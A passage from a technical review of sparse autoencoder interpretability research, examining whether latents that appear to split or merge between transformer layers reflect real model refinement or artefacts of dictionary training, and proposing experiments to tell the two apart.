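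A one-to-one pairing can't represent a split. If one latent splits into four, only one child can be paired with the parent. The other three must be paired with other latents, so they look like new features with no close match. In an ideal split all four children write the same direction, so the decoder weights give little reason to prefer one child over another. The ratings don't recover the missing information, because "evidence" and "evidence in court" could reasonably be rated the same, possibly the same or different. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features clearly don't match one to one.

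They also tested the pairing by skipping a layer. They encoded the stream at one layer, assigned each latent's activation to its partner at the next layer, and decoded the result with the next layer's dictionary. From layer 10 on, skipping a layer this way harmed the model's predictions only slightly.

That result doesn't rule out splits, because if a parent and its children write the same direction, giving the parent's activation to any one child produces the same vector. The test is also easy to pass when a layer changes the residual stream very little. In later layers, the matched latents did only about as well as reusing the previous layer's reconstruction, which involves no matching.

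### Tracing latents to their nearest predecessor

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that latents match one to one. For each latent at a layer, it finds the closest decoder direction in each of the dictionaries for the previous layer's residual stream, the current layer's MLP output and the current layer's attention output. Several later latents can have the same predecessor, so this method can show a split. But each later latent has only one predecessor in the earlier residual stream, so if four latents merge into one, the method links the merged latent to the closest of the four and leaves out the other three. Matching forward, from each latent to its nearest successor, would show merges but miss splits.

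The main survey covers Gemma 2 2B, again with about 16,000 latents per dictionary. Laptev and colleagues took 250 samples from each of four datasets (web pages, simple stories, mathematics and Python code) and five random tokens from each sample. For every latent active on those tokens, they recorded which of its three matched predecessors were also active.

The largest group of latents had no active predecessor. Laptev and colleagues suggest this could reflect sporadic activations or errors in the matching. In roughly the last ten layers, a growing share of latents had an active predecessor only in the previous residual stream, and after layer 18, fewer had one only in the MLP output. They interpret this as later layers forming fewer new features and mostly passing on existing ones.

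Under this scheme, the children of a split may count as inherited. If "evidence" splits only because the next dictionary is finer there, each child's nearest predecessor is the old "evidence" latent, which is active whenever the child is. Both children then count as coming from the residual stream, along with latents that haven't changed. The strict threshold used in GPT-2 small would count the same children as new, so the two surveys' shares of new and inherited features aren't comparable.

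A shared predecessor doesn't prove that a latent has split. Every latent has a nearest neighbor, however distant, and two unrelated new latents can have the same one. The parent may also persist alongside a new, narrower latent. Laptev and colleagues classify latents by origin, which doesn't show whether latents with the same predecessor divide its activations between them.

Including the MLP and attention outputs brings the method closer to measuring what a layer does. If a latent has active predecessors in both the old stream and the MLP output, Laptev and colleagues treat it as a feature that the layer has processed. But this label depends on both the model and three separately trained dictionaries. Latents with an attention predecessor were rare in Gemma 2, where they trained the attention SAEs themselves, and common in a Llama model with published SAEs. They suspect that they didn't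 train their attention SAEs well enough.

When Laptev and colleagues considered the five nearest latents instead of one, they found many more cases with active predecessors in both the residual stream and the MLP output. Some of these extra matches may be accidental, but considering only the nearest latent probably misses real contributions, including those from latents with quite different directions.

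In another test, between layers 14 and 15, matching by nearest direction predicted the next layer's vectors better than one-to-one matching did. This is mild evidence that the true correspondence isn't one-to-one, but it doesn't show whether the exceptions are splits, merges or unrelated latents that happen to share a nearest neighbor.

### How often latents have a close match

Cao, Do and Thai (2026) compare several matching methods in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*. They argue that decoder directions from different layers aren't fully comparable because each SAE learned to reconstruct a different distribution of vectors. Their method represents a latent by the tokens on which it fires most strongly, weighted by activation. To compare latents from two layers, it takes the model's vectors for both sets of tokens at a single layer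 and calculates how far one set would have to move to match the other. It then picks the nearest latent as the match. Unlike the transport plan of Suvorikova and colleagues, it compares one pair of latents at a time and doesn't divide a latent's mass among several counterparts.

For each pair of layers, a language model judged whether the two latents in each of 100 sampled matches were similar. The table gives the percentage judged similar.

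| | GPT-2, layers 5 and 6 | GPT-2, layers 5 and 11 | Gemma 2 2B, layers 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao, Do and Thai | 68.2 | 23.2 | 58.6 |
| Nearest decoder direction | 66.2 | 20.0 | 20.4 |
| SAE Match | 55.6 | 22.2 | 17.2 |

The GPT-2 dictionaries describe the residual stream, while the Gemma dictionaries describe MLP outputs, which may explain much of the difference between the two models. Each MLP computes its output afresh, so adjacent MLP dictionaries are less likely to use the same directions than adjacent residual stream dictionaries. Decoder cosine is therefore much more reliable for matching features in the residual stream, at least between nearby layers.

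Even the best matching method found no similar latent one layer away for about a third of the sampled GPT-2 latents. The unmatched latents might have split or merged, but they might also be new, deleted or poorly described. The reconstructions don't help distinguish these cases. When Cao, Do and Thai replaced latents with their matches between layers 5 and 6, the three methods in the table gave almost identical prediction losses of 3.774 to 3.776, despite a gap of more than 12 percentage points in judged similarity.

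### How much splitting the surveys establish

In the surveys, many latents have close counterparts at the next layer and many don't. Some of those without close counterparts form groups that look like splits or merges, but the surveys don't measure how often splitting happens. To count splits, researchers would need to find later latents that each have a necessity near 1 with the same earlier latent, then check that these latents rarely fire together and jointly cover most of the earlier latent's firing. Counting merges would require the same checks in the opposite direction.

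Links based on necessity alone are common, but looser than this. In Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues connected 64% of active latents to about 50 broad ones through chains of links between layers 2, 5, 8 and 11. However, 99.6% of the links among the broad latents came from overlapping contexts, not from one latent's tokens falling strictly within another's. The same study tracks latents during training using a one-to-one rule with a correlation threshold of 0.5. If a latent split perfectly into three equal children, such a rule would record one surviving latent and two births. If it split into four, each child's correlation with the parent would fall just below 0.5, and the rule would record one death and four births.

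Even a complete count of splits wouldn't show what caused them. The pattern in the first table follows from how the latents divide up tokens, and Suvorikova and colleagues derived it for two dictionaries that describe the same vectors. The child latents can have the same necessity, sufficiency and activation cosine whether a layer adds the distinction between legal and scientific evidence or the distinction was already there.

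The surveys of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 compare dictionaries from different positions in the model, so they don't separate differences caused by the model from differences caused by dictionary training. That would require also comparing two dictionaries trained separately at the same layer, where the model can't contribute to any difference. If half of the latents lacked a close counterpart there too, the same fraction between adjacent layers would not be evidence that the layer had changed anything.

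A multi-layer SAE uses one dictionary for every layer, so there are no separate dictionaries to match. Lawson and colleagues found that its latents tend to be active at several layers when results are pooled over many tokens, and more so as the number of latents grows. Separate training may therefore account for some of the apparent turnover between layers. But a latent can be active at several layers in the pooled results without firing at two layers on the same token, so these results can't be compared directly with the 0.95 threshold or used to estimate how many splits would remain.

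## How separately trained dictionaries can imitate refinement

Suppose attention and the MLP at some layer both output zero for every token, so the vectors that leave the layer are identical to those that enter it. Researchers train one SAE on the vectors before the layer and another on the vectors after it, with the same width, L0 and text but different random starting weights. The earlier dictionary has one latent for the word "evidence", while the later one has three, for legal, scientific and everyday uses. If the three uses are equally common, each of the later latents has a necessity of 1 with the earlier one, a sufficiency of 0.33 and an activation cosine of 0.58. A complete split would produce the same values, even though this layer did not change the vectors.

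The dictionaries have the same width, so the later one must have two fewer latents for something else. It might have one latent for "season" where the earlier one has three, for sport, television and the weather. If dividing "season" lowers the loss as much as dividing "evidence", the two dictionaries are equally good, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches. Someone surveying this layer would find one split and one merge.

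### How often dictionaries at the same layer disagree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much the starting weights matter. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They paired the latents of one SAE one-to-one with those of the other, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

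Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% in Llama 3 8B with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Figures like these provide a base rate for judging a mismatch between adjacent layers.

The base rate depends heavily on the type of SAE. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 small, again changing only the starting weights. For each latent in one dictionary, they checked whether each of the others had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Many latents reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. Other designs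 gave different results at a similar L0:

| SAE type | L0 | Latents that reappear at least 95% of the time | Latents that reappear at most 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 dictionaries were the most consistent but reconstructed the vectors less accurately. The GPT-2 dictionaries that Balcells and colleagues compared also use an L1 penalty, so differences in starting weights are probably not the main reason more than half of their latents had no close counterpart at the next layer. However, their threshold, an activation correlation of 0.95, is much stricter than a decoder cosine of 0.7, so it may pick up differences between seeds that the table doesn't show.

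For Gemma 2, shared starting weights make adjacent dictionaries look more alike. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. They expect the successful matches that Balagansky and colleagues found between layers to depend on this shared seed. Dictionaries trained on the same model from independent starting weights would probably have matched less well.

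Seed noise also varies with depth. In TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of latents that almost never reappear fell from 21.9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 small to 3.1% at layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B it fell from 4.2% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18. By contrast, Balcells and colleagues found that more latents appear and disappear between layers late in the model. If L1 dictionaries behave like TopK ones, seed noise can't explain that increase.

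Gerasimov and colleagues also compared each latent with the dictionary for the next layer. Latents that reliably reappeared when training began from new starting weights were much more likely to have a similar direction in the next layer's dictionary than latents that didn't. Many latents that seem to vanish between layers could therefore have vanished if the dictionary had simply been retrained on the same layer.

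### How much of the disagreement is splitting

None of these studies reports what share of the disagreement between seeds consists of splits and merges, but some of their results limit how large that share can be. Suppose one dictionary has three latents for "evidence" that all share the direction of the other dictionary's single latent. All three have a match if several latents may share a counterpart, but only one does in a one-to-one pairing. If such splits were frequent, the two matching rules would give different results. Gerasimov and colleagues found instead that the sets of matched latents under the two rules overlapped by 97.8%, and Paulo and Belrose also found almost no difference.

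Splits into latents with different directions could still be common. For example, an equal composite of three perpendicular features is less similar to each feature than the 0.7 threshold requires, so it would have no match under either rule. Paulo and Belrose found that unmatched latents are usually unrelated in meaning to their nearest counterparts, which suggests that splitting doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

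They also argue that absorption isn't the main cause. Overlap between seeds fell with more active latents and rose with longer training. If absorption were the main cause, the opposite should have happened, because absorption becomes less common with more active latents and more common with longer training. Wider dictionaries did overlap less, which fits both splitting and absorption, but they also have more rare latents, which might differ between seeds for other reasons.

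Some of the disagreement between dictionaries seems to come from dividing the same region in different places. Taken together, the directions of the latents that rarely reappear occupy a smaller part of the space than those of the reliable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that this part was largely the same in every dictionary, even though the individual directions differed.

They reproduced the effect with artificial data built from 100 known features. Eighty of the features had generic directions in a 32-dimensional space, and the other 20 lay in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from any starting weights, but a latent for a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

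This kind of noise can look like a split and a merge at once. Suppose an earlier and a later dictionary each divide a circle of values into four equal arcs, with one latent per arc, but the boundaries in one are halfway between those in the other. Each latent then shares half of its tokens with each of two latents in the other dictionary. An earlier latent appears to split in two when followed forward, and two earlier latents appear to merge when a later latent is followed back. Necessity and sufficiency are both 0.5, which distinguishes this case from a clean split, where necessity would be 1.

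Rare latents account for much of the disagreement between seeds. Suvorikova and colleagues ranked the latents in dictionaries for GPT-2 small and two other models by energy, their average squared activation. Across several combinations of model and width, the latents that supplied the last 10% of the energy accounted for 28–40% of the mismatch, while those that supplied the first 50% accounted for 16–29%. The narrow children of a split often have low energy, so they tend to fall in the least reproducible part of the dictionary.

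### Differences in L0

A difference in L0 between two dictionaries can also produce an apparent split. Suppose that "evidence" in a trial report has the vector e + c both before and after a layer, where e is the direction for the word and c is the direction for legal writing. A dictionary with many active latents per token can represent this vector with its "evidence" and "legal writing" latents. A dictionary with few active latents per token can use a single composite latent for court evidence instead. "Evidence" appears to split if the sparser dictionary is at the later layer, and court evidence appears to merge back into "evidence" if it is at the earlier layer.

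The Gemma Scope dictionaries that Balagansky and colleagues matched have an L0 of 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125 at layers 0 to 4. Because L0 falls at layer 3 and rises at layer 4, a composite could appear between layers 2 and 3 and disappear between layers 3 and 4 without any change in how the model represents the concept. From layer 5 to layer 24, L0 stays between 68 and 83.

Balagansky and colleagues think differences in L0 are the main reason they found almost no pairs with the same meaning in early layers. When they chose dictionaries with more similar L0 values, the matched latents predicted the next layer's vectors more accurately. They don't report whether the meanings also agreed more often.

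However, L0 rises only from 68 to 77 between layers 5 and 10, and pairs with the same meaning were still rare there, so something else must contribute. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. Their other measure, how often paired latents fire together, was also low in early layers but didn't fall to zero, so the pairing was probably better than the descriptions indicated.

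An unsuitable L0 can distort latents even when it is the same at both layers. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built vectors from five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so that two were present on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each took on part of the first feature's direction, even though training had started from the correct solution. Comparing decoder directions would show all four latents as partly related to the first feature, as the children of a split would be.

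In a larger test, an average of 11 out of 50 features were present at once. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, whereas with an L0 of 18 many latents were still correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than an SAE that used the true features (4.88), so the error did not indicate the problem.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low, and that the right L0 depends on how many features are present in a typical vector. That number could easily differ between layers, for example because attention adds context, so an L0 of 70 might suit one layer and be too low for the next. Using the same L0 at every layer removes one difference between the dictionaries but doesn't guarantee that they have the same granularity.

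### Dead latents and competition for latents

Dead latents, which never fire after training, count toward a dictionary's nominal width but do nothing. If two dictionaries each have 16,384 latents, but 5% are dead in one and 30% in the other, they have about 15,600 and 11,500 working latents. The first has over a third more working latents than the second, and this difference can split latents just as widening a dictionary can.

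SAE training often includes steps to prevent dead latents. In the SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, a latent that stays silent for more than 20 consecutive batches receives an extra training signal that pushes it toward what the active latents fail to reconstruct. Such measures reduce the number of dead latents but may not make it equal at every layer. Reporting only the nominal width hides any difference, which researchers can measure by counting the latents that fire on a large sample of text.

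Even if all latents work, the number available for one concept depends on what else the layer contains. Suppose that separating legal from other uses of "evidence" would lower the loss by 8 units at both of two adjacent layers. At the earlier layer, every latent in the dictionary already lowers the loss by at least 10 units, so reassigning one to this distinction would raise the loss. The next layer removes some unrelated content from the residual stream, and the least useful latent there lowers the loss by only 6 units. Training can now lower the loss by using that latent for the legal uses of "evidence" instead, even though the layer didn't change how "evidence" is represented.

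This effect should be strongest where the amount of content changes quickly from layer to layer. One measure of that content is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which the vectors vary. If intrinsic dimension peaks at some layer, a dictionary of fixed width has more to cover there, and its latents may be broader. Concepts would then appear to merge before the peak and split after it.

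*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) provides some evidence that dictionaries of the same size cover some layers better than others. It studied a transformer trained on medical records, using SAEs with 3,072 latents, 16 of them active at a time, at each of ten positions in the model. The SAEs explained nearly all the variance at the input, the least at layer 6, and somewhat more again toward the output. This doesn't show that any particular concept had fewer latents at layer 6, because the unexplained variance could have come from content that no latent covered.

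*GPT and Prejudice* (2025) tries to compensate for such differences by using wider dictionaries at later layers, on the assumption that later layers hold more features. For an eight-layer model, it uses 2,688 latents at layers 1 and 2, 3,584 at layers 3 to 5, and 4,480 at layers 6 to 8, with 50 active at every layer. Any split between layers 2 and 3 or between layers 5 and 6 could therefore be an ordinary split caused by the wider dictionary. But if later layers do hold more features, a constant width would have made the later dictionaries too coarse, and features would have seemed to merge.

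### Absorption in different places

Absorption can also affect different cases in different dictionaries. Suppose both dictionaries have a latent for words that start with S. In the earlier dictionary, a latent for "short" has absorbed that word, so the broad latent doesn't fire on it. The later dictionary has no latent for "short", but has one that has absorbed "snake". The "short" latent then appears to merge into the broad latent, and the "snake" latent appears to split off from it, even though the model represents the first letter of both words the same way throughout.

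The effect on similarity scores can be larger than the number of absorbed cases suggests. Let φ be the fraction of the first-letter feature's energy that each dictionary's narrow latent absorbs, with no overlap between the two. Each broad latent keeps 1 − φ of the energy, but they fire together only on 1 − 2φ of it. Their activation cosine is

(1 − 2φ) / (1 − φ)

At φ = 0.05, this is 0.947, just below the 0.95 threshold that Balcells and colleagues used. If each dictionary absorbed a different 5%, a comparison using that threshold would therefore record one broad latent as disappearing and another as appearing.

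It is unclear how often this happens. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own SAEs, but they trained them on MLP outputs and used a test designed mainly for the residual stream.

### Misleading labels

Researchers rarely read the activating text for thousands of latents. They usually rely on short labels that a language model writes after seeing the text on which each latent fires most strongly. These labels can suggest a split or a merge even when the two latents being compared are almost identical.

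One example is a chain of latents that Balcells and colleagues followed through GPT-2 small. GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, which the table shortens.

| Layer | Label | Correlation with the latent at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Panic and anxiety | 0.97 |
| 1 | Intense fear or alarm | 0.99 |
| 2 | The word "panic" | 0.99 |
| 3 | Fear or distress | 0.99 |
| 4 | Urgency or crisis | 0.98 |
| 5 | The concept of panic | 0.96 |

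All six latents most likely respond to much the same words, and their labels describe those words at different levels of generality. The labels narrow from a general idea of fear to a single word at layer 2, broaden again at layer 3, move on to urgency and then return to panic, but the correlations make it very unlikely that the model's representation changes in this way. By the square-root rule for splits, a later latent that keeps only part of an earlier latent's firing must keep about 98% of the earlier latent's energy to reach a correlation of 0.99. The latent at layer 1 could therefore narrow to the word "panic" at layer 2 only if that word already accounted for about 98% of its energy.

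The same calculation applies to a pair of latents from layers 10 and 11 with a correlation of 0.976. The later latent, labeled as the name "Don", would keep about 95% of the energy of the earlier one, labeled as people's names. The earlier latent therefore probably responded mainly to "Don" as well, although the labels make the pair look like a split.

Balcells and colleagues confirmed several such errors by reading the activating tokens. A latent labeled as padding or cushioning actually responds to the words "pad" and "pads". Another, labeled as a geographical location, responds to the letters "ria". Each had a correlation of about 0.99 with a differently labeled latent at the next layer. The researchers suggest using such contradictions between neighboring latents to find wrong labels.

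Poor labels can also make latents that don't match look like a merge. In one of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries, a latent was labeled as firing on abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, and this label predicted its firing fairly well. Its partner in the other dictionary had the much broader label "punctuation marks". If the dictionaries had come from adjacent layers, this pair could have been mistaken for a merge. But the broader label predicted its latent's firing no better than chance, and the cosine similarity between the two latents was only 0.44.

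Labels can mislead even when they predict a latent's firing well. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents reappeared when the dictionary was retrained from new starting weights, yet their labels could still score highly when another model used them to predict which passages would activate the latents. For the trained GPT-2, the labels gave some indication of which latents were reliable. Labels of latents that almost never reappeared mentioned a substring 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the most reliable latents. An apparent split into latents for particular letter sequences therefore deserves more suspicion than a split into latents for phrases.

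### Whether latents become narrower with depth

If two dictionaries are trained the same way and describe the same vectors, either could be called the earlier one, so mismatches between them should produce splits and merges about equally often. If latents consistently became narrower with depth, that would need another explanation, and refinement by the model would be an obvious candidate.

But training conditions can also change with depth. The dictionaries in *GPT and Prejudice* widen with depth by design, which could produce such a drift. In Gemma Scope, L0 is mostly above 100 in the early layers before it settles at around 70. A lower L0 favors narrow composites, so this change could also produce a drift in the early layers. A drift would be good evidence of refinement only if researchers had ruled out changes in L0, working width and competing content as its cause.

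No published study appears to have measured this drift directly. Balcells and colleagues describe examples of latents that become more specialized, but they don't count how many become more general. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* gives the usual description of depth, in which shallow layers capture low-level features and deeper layers capture high-level patterns. This doesn't imply that features narrow with depth, because a high-level pattern could be broader or narrower than the word-level features that precede it.

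The closest available measurement is in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026), which classifies latents from their weights alone. For each latent, Liu and Deng calculated which output tokens its decoder direction makes more likely. They then counted the latents that favor a coherent group of tokens, such as different forms of "trust". They counted a latent only if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens.

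In Gemma 2, the share of such latents was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from almost zero to more than 50% at the last layer. When Liu and Deng instead looked at which input tokens the encoder responds to, the share in Llama started high and became negligible after the first third of the model. They attribute the difference between the models to the fact that Gemma uses the same embeddings for input and output, while Llama uses separate ones.

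Of these trends, only the rise in Llama's output measure resembles a steady narrowing, and it may only reflect the model preparing to choose the next token. Token coherence is also an imperfect measure of how narrow a latent is. A latent for "evidence" and another for "evidence" in court could favor equally coherent groups of tokens, so a split between them might not change the count.

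## Experiments that tell the two kinds of splitting apart

Suppose a survey finds a parent latent for "evidence" at layer t and two child latents at layer t+1, one for evidence in court and one for other evidence. The vectors before and after the layer are x(t) and x(t+1). To find out whether the layer added the distinction, researchers can run the later dictionary on the earlier vectors, compare narrow and wide dictionaries at both layers, or train a classifier to detect the distinction directly. Each method can be misleading, but mostly in different ways.

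### Running the later dictionary on earlier vectors

A survey compares two dictionaries that differ in both training and input. If researchers instead run the layer t+1 SAE on both x(t) and x(t+1), the dictionary stays the same, so any difference in how the children fire comes from the vectors. This extends Droste and colleagues' comparison with and without the MLP output, because x(t) is x(t+1) minus everything the layer added.

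The earlier vectors need a correction first. Lawson and colleagues confirmed that the average length of residual stream vectors grows from layer to layer, and they subtract each layer's average vector before comparing layers. A similar correction for this experiment is

x′ = μ(t+1) + (s(t+1)/s(t)) × (x(t) − μ(t))

where μ is the average vector at a layer and s is the typical distance of the vectors from that average.

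Skipping the correction can keep a latent from firing when it should. Suppose the court child is the composite latent from the earlier example, with an activation of √2(e·x + c·x − 1), where e stands for "evidence" and c for legal writing. Its activation on e + c is 1.41. If the earlier vector has the same content but 90% of the length, the activation falls by a fifth, to 1.13. At half the length, the latent doesn't fire.

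After the correction, the result depends on how much legal context x(t) already contains. In the table, the other child's activation is e·x − c·x when that difference is positive.

| Vector for "evidence" in court at layer t | Activation of the court child | Activation of the other child |
|---|---|---|
| e + c | 1.41 | 0 |
| e + 0.5c | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| e | 0 | 1 |

Outside court, the vector is e, which gives 0 and 1. In the top row, the children already separate the two uses, so the layer didn't create the split. In the bottom row, they respond to both uses in the same way, as expected if the layer added the legal context. In the middle row, the distinction is half as strong as it later becomes. Researchers can then add only the attention output to x(t) and encode the sum. If the court child fires as it does at layer t+1, attention supplied what was missing.

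If the child latents don't fire on x(t), this is only limited evidence that the layer created the distinction, because the layer may have rotated an existing distinction into directions that the later encoder detects and the earlier vectors don't use. A useful control is to test latents in the later SAE that have nearly identical counterparts in the earlier one. If these also misfire on x(t), the later SAE doesn't work well enough on the earlier layer's activations for the test to be informative.

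*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* shows one way to run such checks. It ran SAEs trained on one version of a language model on the other version's activations, and compared L0, reconstruction error, explained variance and the effect on the model's predictions. The SAEs transferred surprisingly well, except on tokens with unusually long activation vectors, such as the beginning-of-text marker. The activations came from the same layer in both versions, so the result may not hold between different layers, but excluding these outlier tokens is sensible in either case.

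An affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant, could undo a rotation. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, by Chen, Merullo and colleagues, uses such maps to move SAE weights between models of different sizes. But between layers, a fitted map could also turn e + 0.2c into e + c. The children would then fire normally even though the layer had made the distinction five times as strong. If the children separate the two uses only after an affine map, the distinction existed at layer t, but in different directions or at a different strength.

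### Comparing widths at both layers

A wider dictionary at layer t may already contain the children. Training a narrow and a wide SAE at each layer gives four dictionaries, and the two explanations differ in what they predict for one of them:

| Dictionary | If only the dictionaries differ | If the layer adds the distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, layer t | Parent | Parent |
| Wide, layer t | Children | Parent |
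| Narrow, layer t+1 | Children | Children |
| Wide, layer t+1 | Children | Children |

The wide dictionary at layer t+1 serves as a control. If it lacks the children too, wide dictionaries trained this way don't reliably find the distinction, and we can conclude little from the children's absence at layer t.

A wide dictionary will probably split "evidence" in some way at either layer, for instance by the preceding word. So besides counting children, researchers need to check whether the latents at layer t separate the same tokens as the children at layer t+1, preferably on text labeled as legal or non-legal.

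Several latents in the wide dictionary may also represent the distinction together. Even two SAEs that differ only in their random seed often match better when each latent is matched to a combination of latents instead of a single one. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared graphs of how latents at one layer influence latents at another, and found that one-to-one matching between seeds recovered 0.22 of a graph, while sparse combinations of latents recovered 0.57. Before concluding that a child is missing, researchers should test whether a few latents together, such as "evidence" and "legal writing", predict its firing.

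An experiment with more than two widths may show the split at both layers but at different widths, say at 65,000 latents at layer t and at 16,000 at layer t+1. Either the layer strengthened the distinction, or it removed other content, which freed latents for this distinction. If the average vectors for the two uses of "evidence" are 0.2 apart at layer t and 1 apart at layer t+1, after correcting for scale, the layer strengthened the distinction. If the distance hasn't changed, reduced competition for latents is the more likely cause.

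Two public collections have the dictionaries for this experiment. *Gemma Scope* covers the Gemma 2 models, and its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers the Gemma 3 models. The table lists the residual stream SAEs in both collections.

| Model | Widths at every layer | Longer series of widths |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 and 65,536 | 16,384 to 524,288, at layer 12 |
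| Gemma 2 9B | 16,384 and 131,072 | 16,384 to 524,288, at layer 20 |
| Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | 16,384 and 262,144 | 16,384 to about a million, at four layers of each model |

The four dictionaries are therefore available for any two adjacent layers of these models, but a finer series of widths is not. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* adds SAEs with several nested widths at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. The narrow and wide dictionaries in a nested SAE come from the same training run, which removes one source of arbitrary differences between them.

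*Gemma Scope* trained its 16,384-latent SAEs on 4 billion tokens and the next size up on 8 billion, so the narrow and wide dictionaries differ in training data as well as width. It also includes several SAEs with different L0 values for each layer and width, so researchers have to pick SAEs with matching L0 values.

The *Gemma Scope 2* training penalizes departures from a target L0 of 10 or 100 at every layer, so matching should be easier. But McDougall and colleagues also used Matryoshka training, which tends to keep broad latents firing alongside narrow ones. The parent may therefore survive a split, which makes the appearance of children a better sign of splitting than the loss of the parent. Repeat runs with other random seeds exist only at the four layers with the longer series (7, 13, 17 and 22 in the 1B model). No two of these are adjacent, so the collection can't be used to measure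 how much adjacent layers would differ because of seeds alone.

The surveys of Gemma 2 by Balagansky and colleagues and by Laptev and colleagues didn't make this comparison, since they used only the narrowest dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues list matching latents across adjacent layers and understanding width-wise splitting as separate open problems, and the four-way comparison would address both.

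Researchers who train their own dictionaries could also start training one layer's dictionary from an adjacent layer's. *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghilardi, Belotti et al., 2024) explored fine-tuning SAEs from nearby layers to save computation. A shared starting point should reduce arbitrary differences between adjacent dictionaries. However, the second dictionary might keep the first one's divisions only because it started with them, which would hide real changes between the layers.

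### Probing for the distinction

Researchers can test for the distinction without an SAE by using a linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of a vector's entries with a threshold. For the "evidence" split, they collect tokens on which the parent fires, label each as legal or not, and train one probe on x(t) and another on x(t+1). If only the dictionaries differ, both probes should do about equally well on new documents. If the layer added the distinction, the probe on x(t) should do little better than guessing.

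The labels should come from the text, not from the children's activations. An SAE computes those activations from x(t+1), so labels based on them would give the later probe an unfair advantage.

Probes can find patterns that have little to do with the distinction. The vectors in GPT-2 small have 768 numbers, and a linear probe can fit any labeling of up to 769 vectors in general position, so accuracy on the training examples is meaningless for small samples. Testing on new documents solves this problem but doesn't rule out confounding. If "evidence" tends to come later in legal documents than in others, a probe can beat guessing by using the token's position, which GPT-2 encodes in the vector before the first layer. The two groups should therefore match in position, neighboring words and similar properties.

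Accuracy is also a poor measure of how strong a distinction is. If nothing else in the vectors varied, a probe could separate e + 0.01c from e as reliably as e + c from e, so a layer could make the distinction a hundred times stronger while accuracy stayed at 100%. The distance between the two groups, relative to the spread within each, is a better measure.

A failed linear probe is not conclusive either, because some distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two properties holds, can be present in a form that no single threshold can separate. A small neural network might detect them, but it could also compute a distinction that the model had not yet computed.

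The three experiments are related, because the encoder of a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is a weighted sum with a threshold, like a linear probe. If a court latent at layer t separates the two uses, a linear probe on the same vectors can too. The reverse doesn't always hold, because a probe can work with a weak signal, while an SAE will have a latent for the distinction only if that lowers its loss enough.

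### Readable, separate and used

If a wide SAE and a probe both succeed at layer t, the model's vectors there contain enough information to tell court evidence from other evidence, so the layer didn't introduce that information. The layer may still have given court evidence a direction of its own, or the model may never use the distinction.

Researchers need all four cases to test for a separate direction, because a sample with only "evidence" tokens can't show what is special about the combination. They can fit a linear regression with a target of 1 for "evidence" in court and 0 for the other three cases. The table shows the best fit's outputs when all four cases are equally common.

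| | Vectors contain only e and c | Vectors also contain a direction n for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| "evidence" in court | 0.75 | 1 |
| "evidence" elsewhere | 0.25 | 0 |
| Another word in court | 0.25 | 0 |
| Another word elsewhere | −0.25 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both columns give perfect accuracy, so a successful probe or latent isn't enough to establish a separate direction. The outputs before thresholding can provide that evidence, because they are exact only when the interaction term is present. In real data, noise makes the outputs inexact, so the comparison between the two layers matters more than either layer's values.

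Even if a probe can read information from the model, the model may not use it. An attention head with random weights still mixes vectors from earlier positions into later ones, so words like "judge" would leave traces at "evidence" even in an untrained network, and a probe could pick them up. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes a similar problem with readable latents. Running the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of the accuracy doesn't depend on anything the model learned.

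To test directly whether the model uses the distinction, researchers can change it and measure the effect on the model's output. For example, at the word "evidence" in a trial report, they can replace the activation's component along the probe's direction with its average value in other texts. If the model becomes less likely to predict legal words next, it uses something along that direction. If nothing changes, the model may still use the distinction, because the probe may have found a direction that only correlates with the one the model uses.

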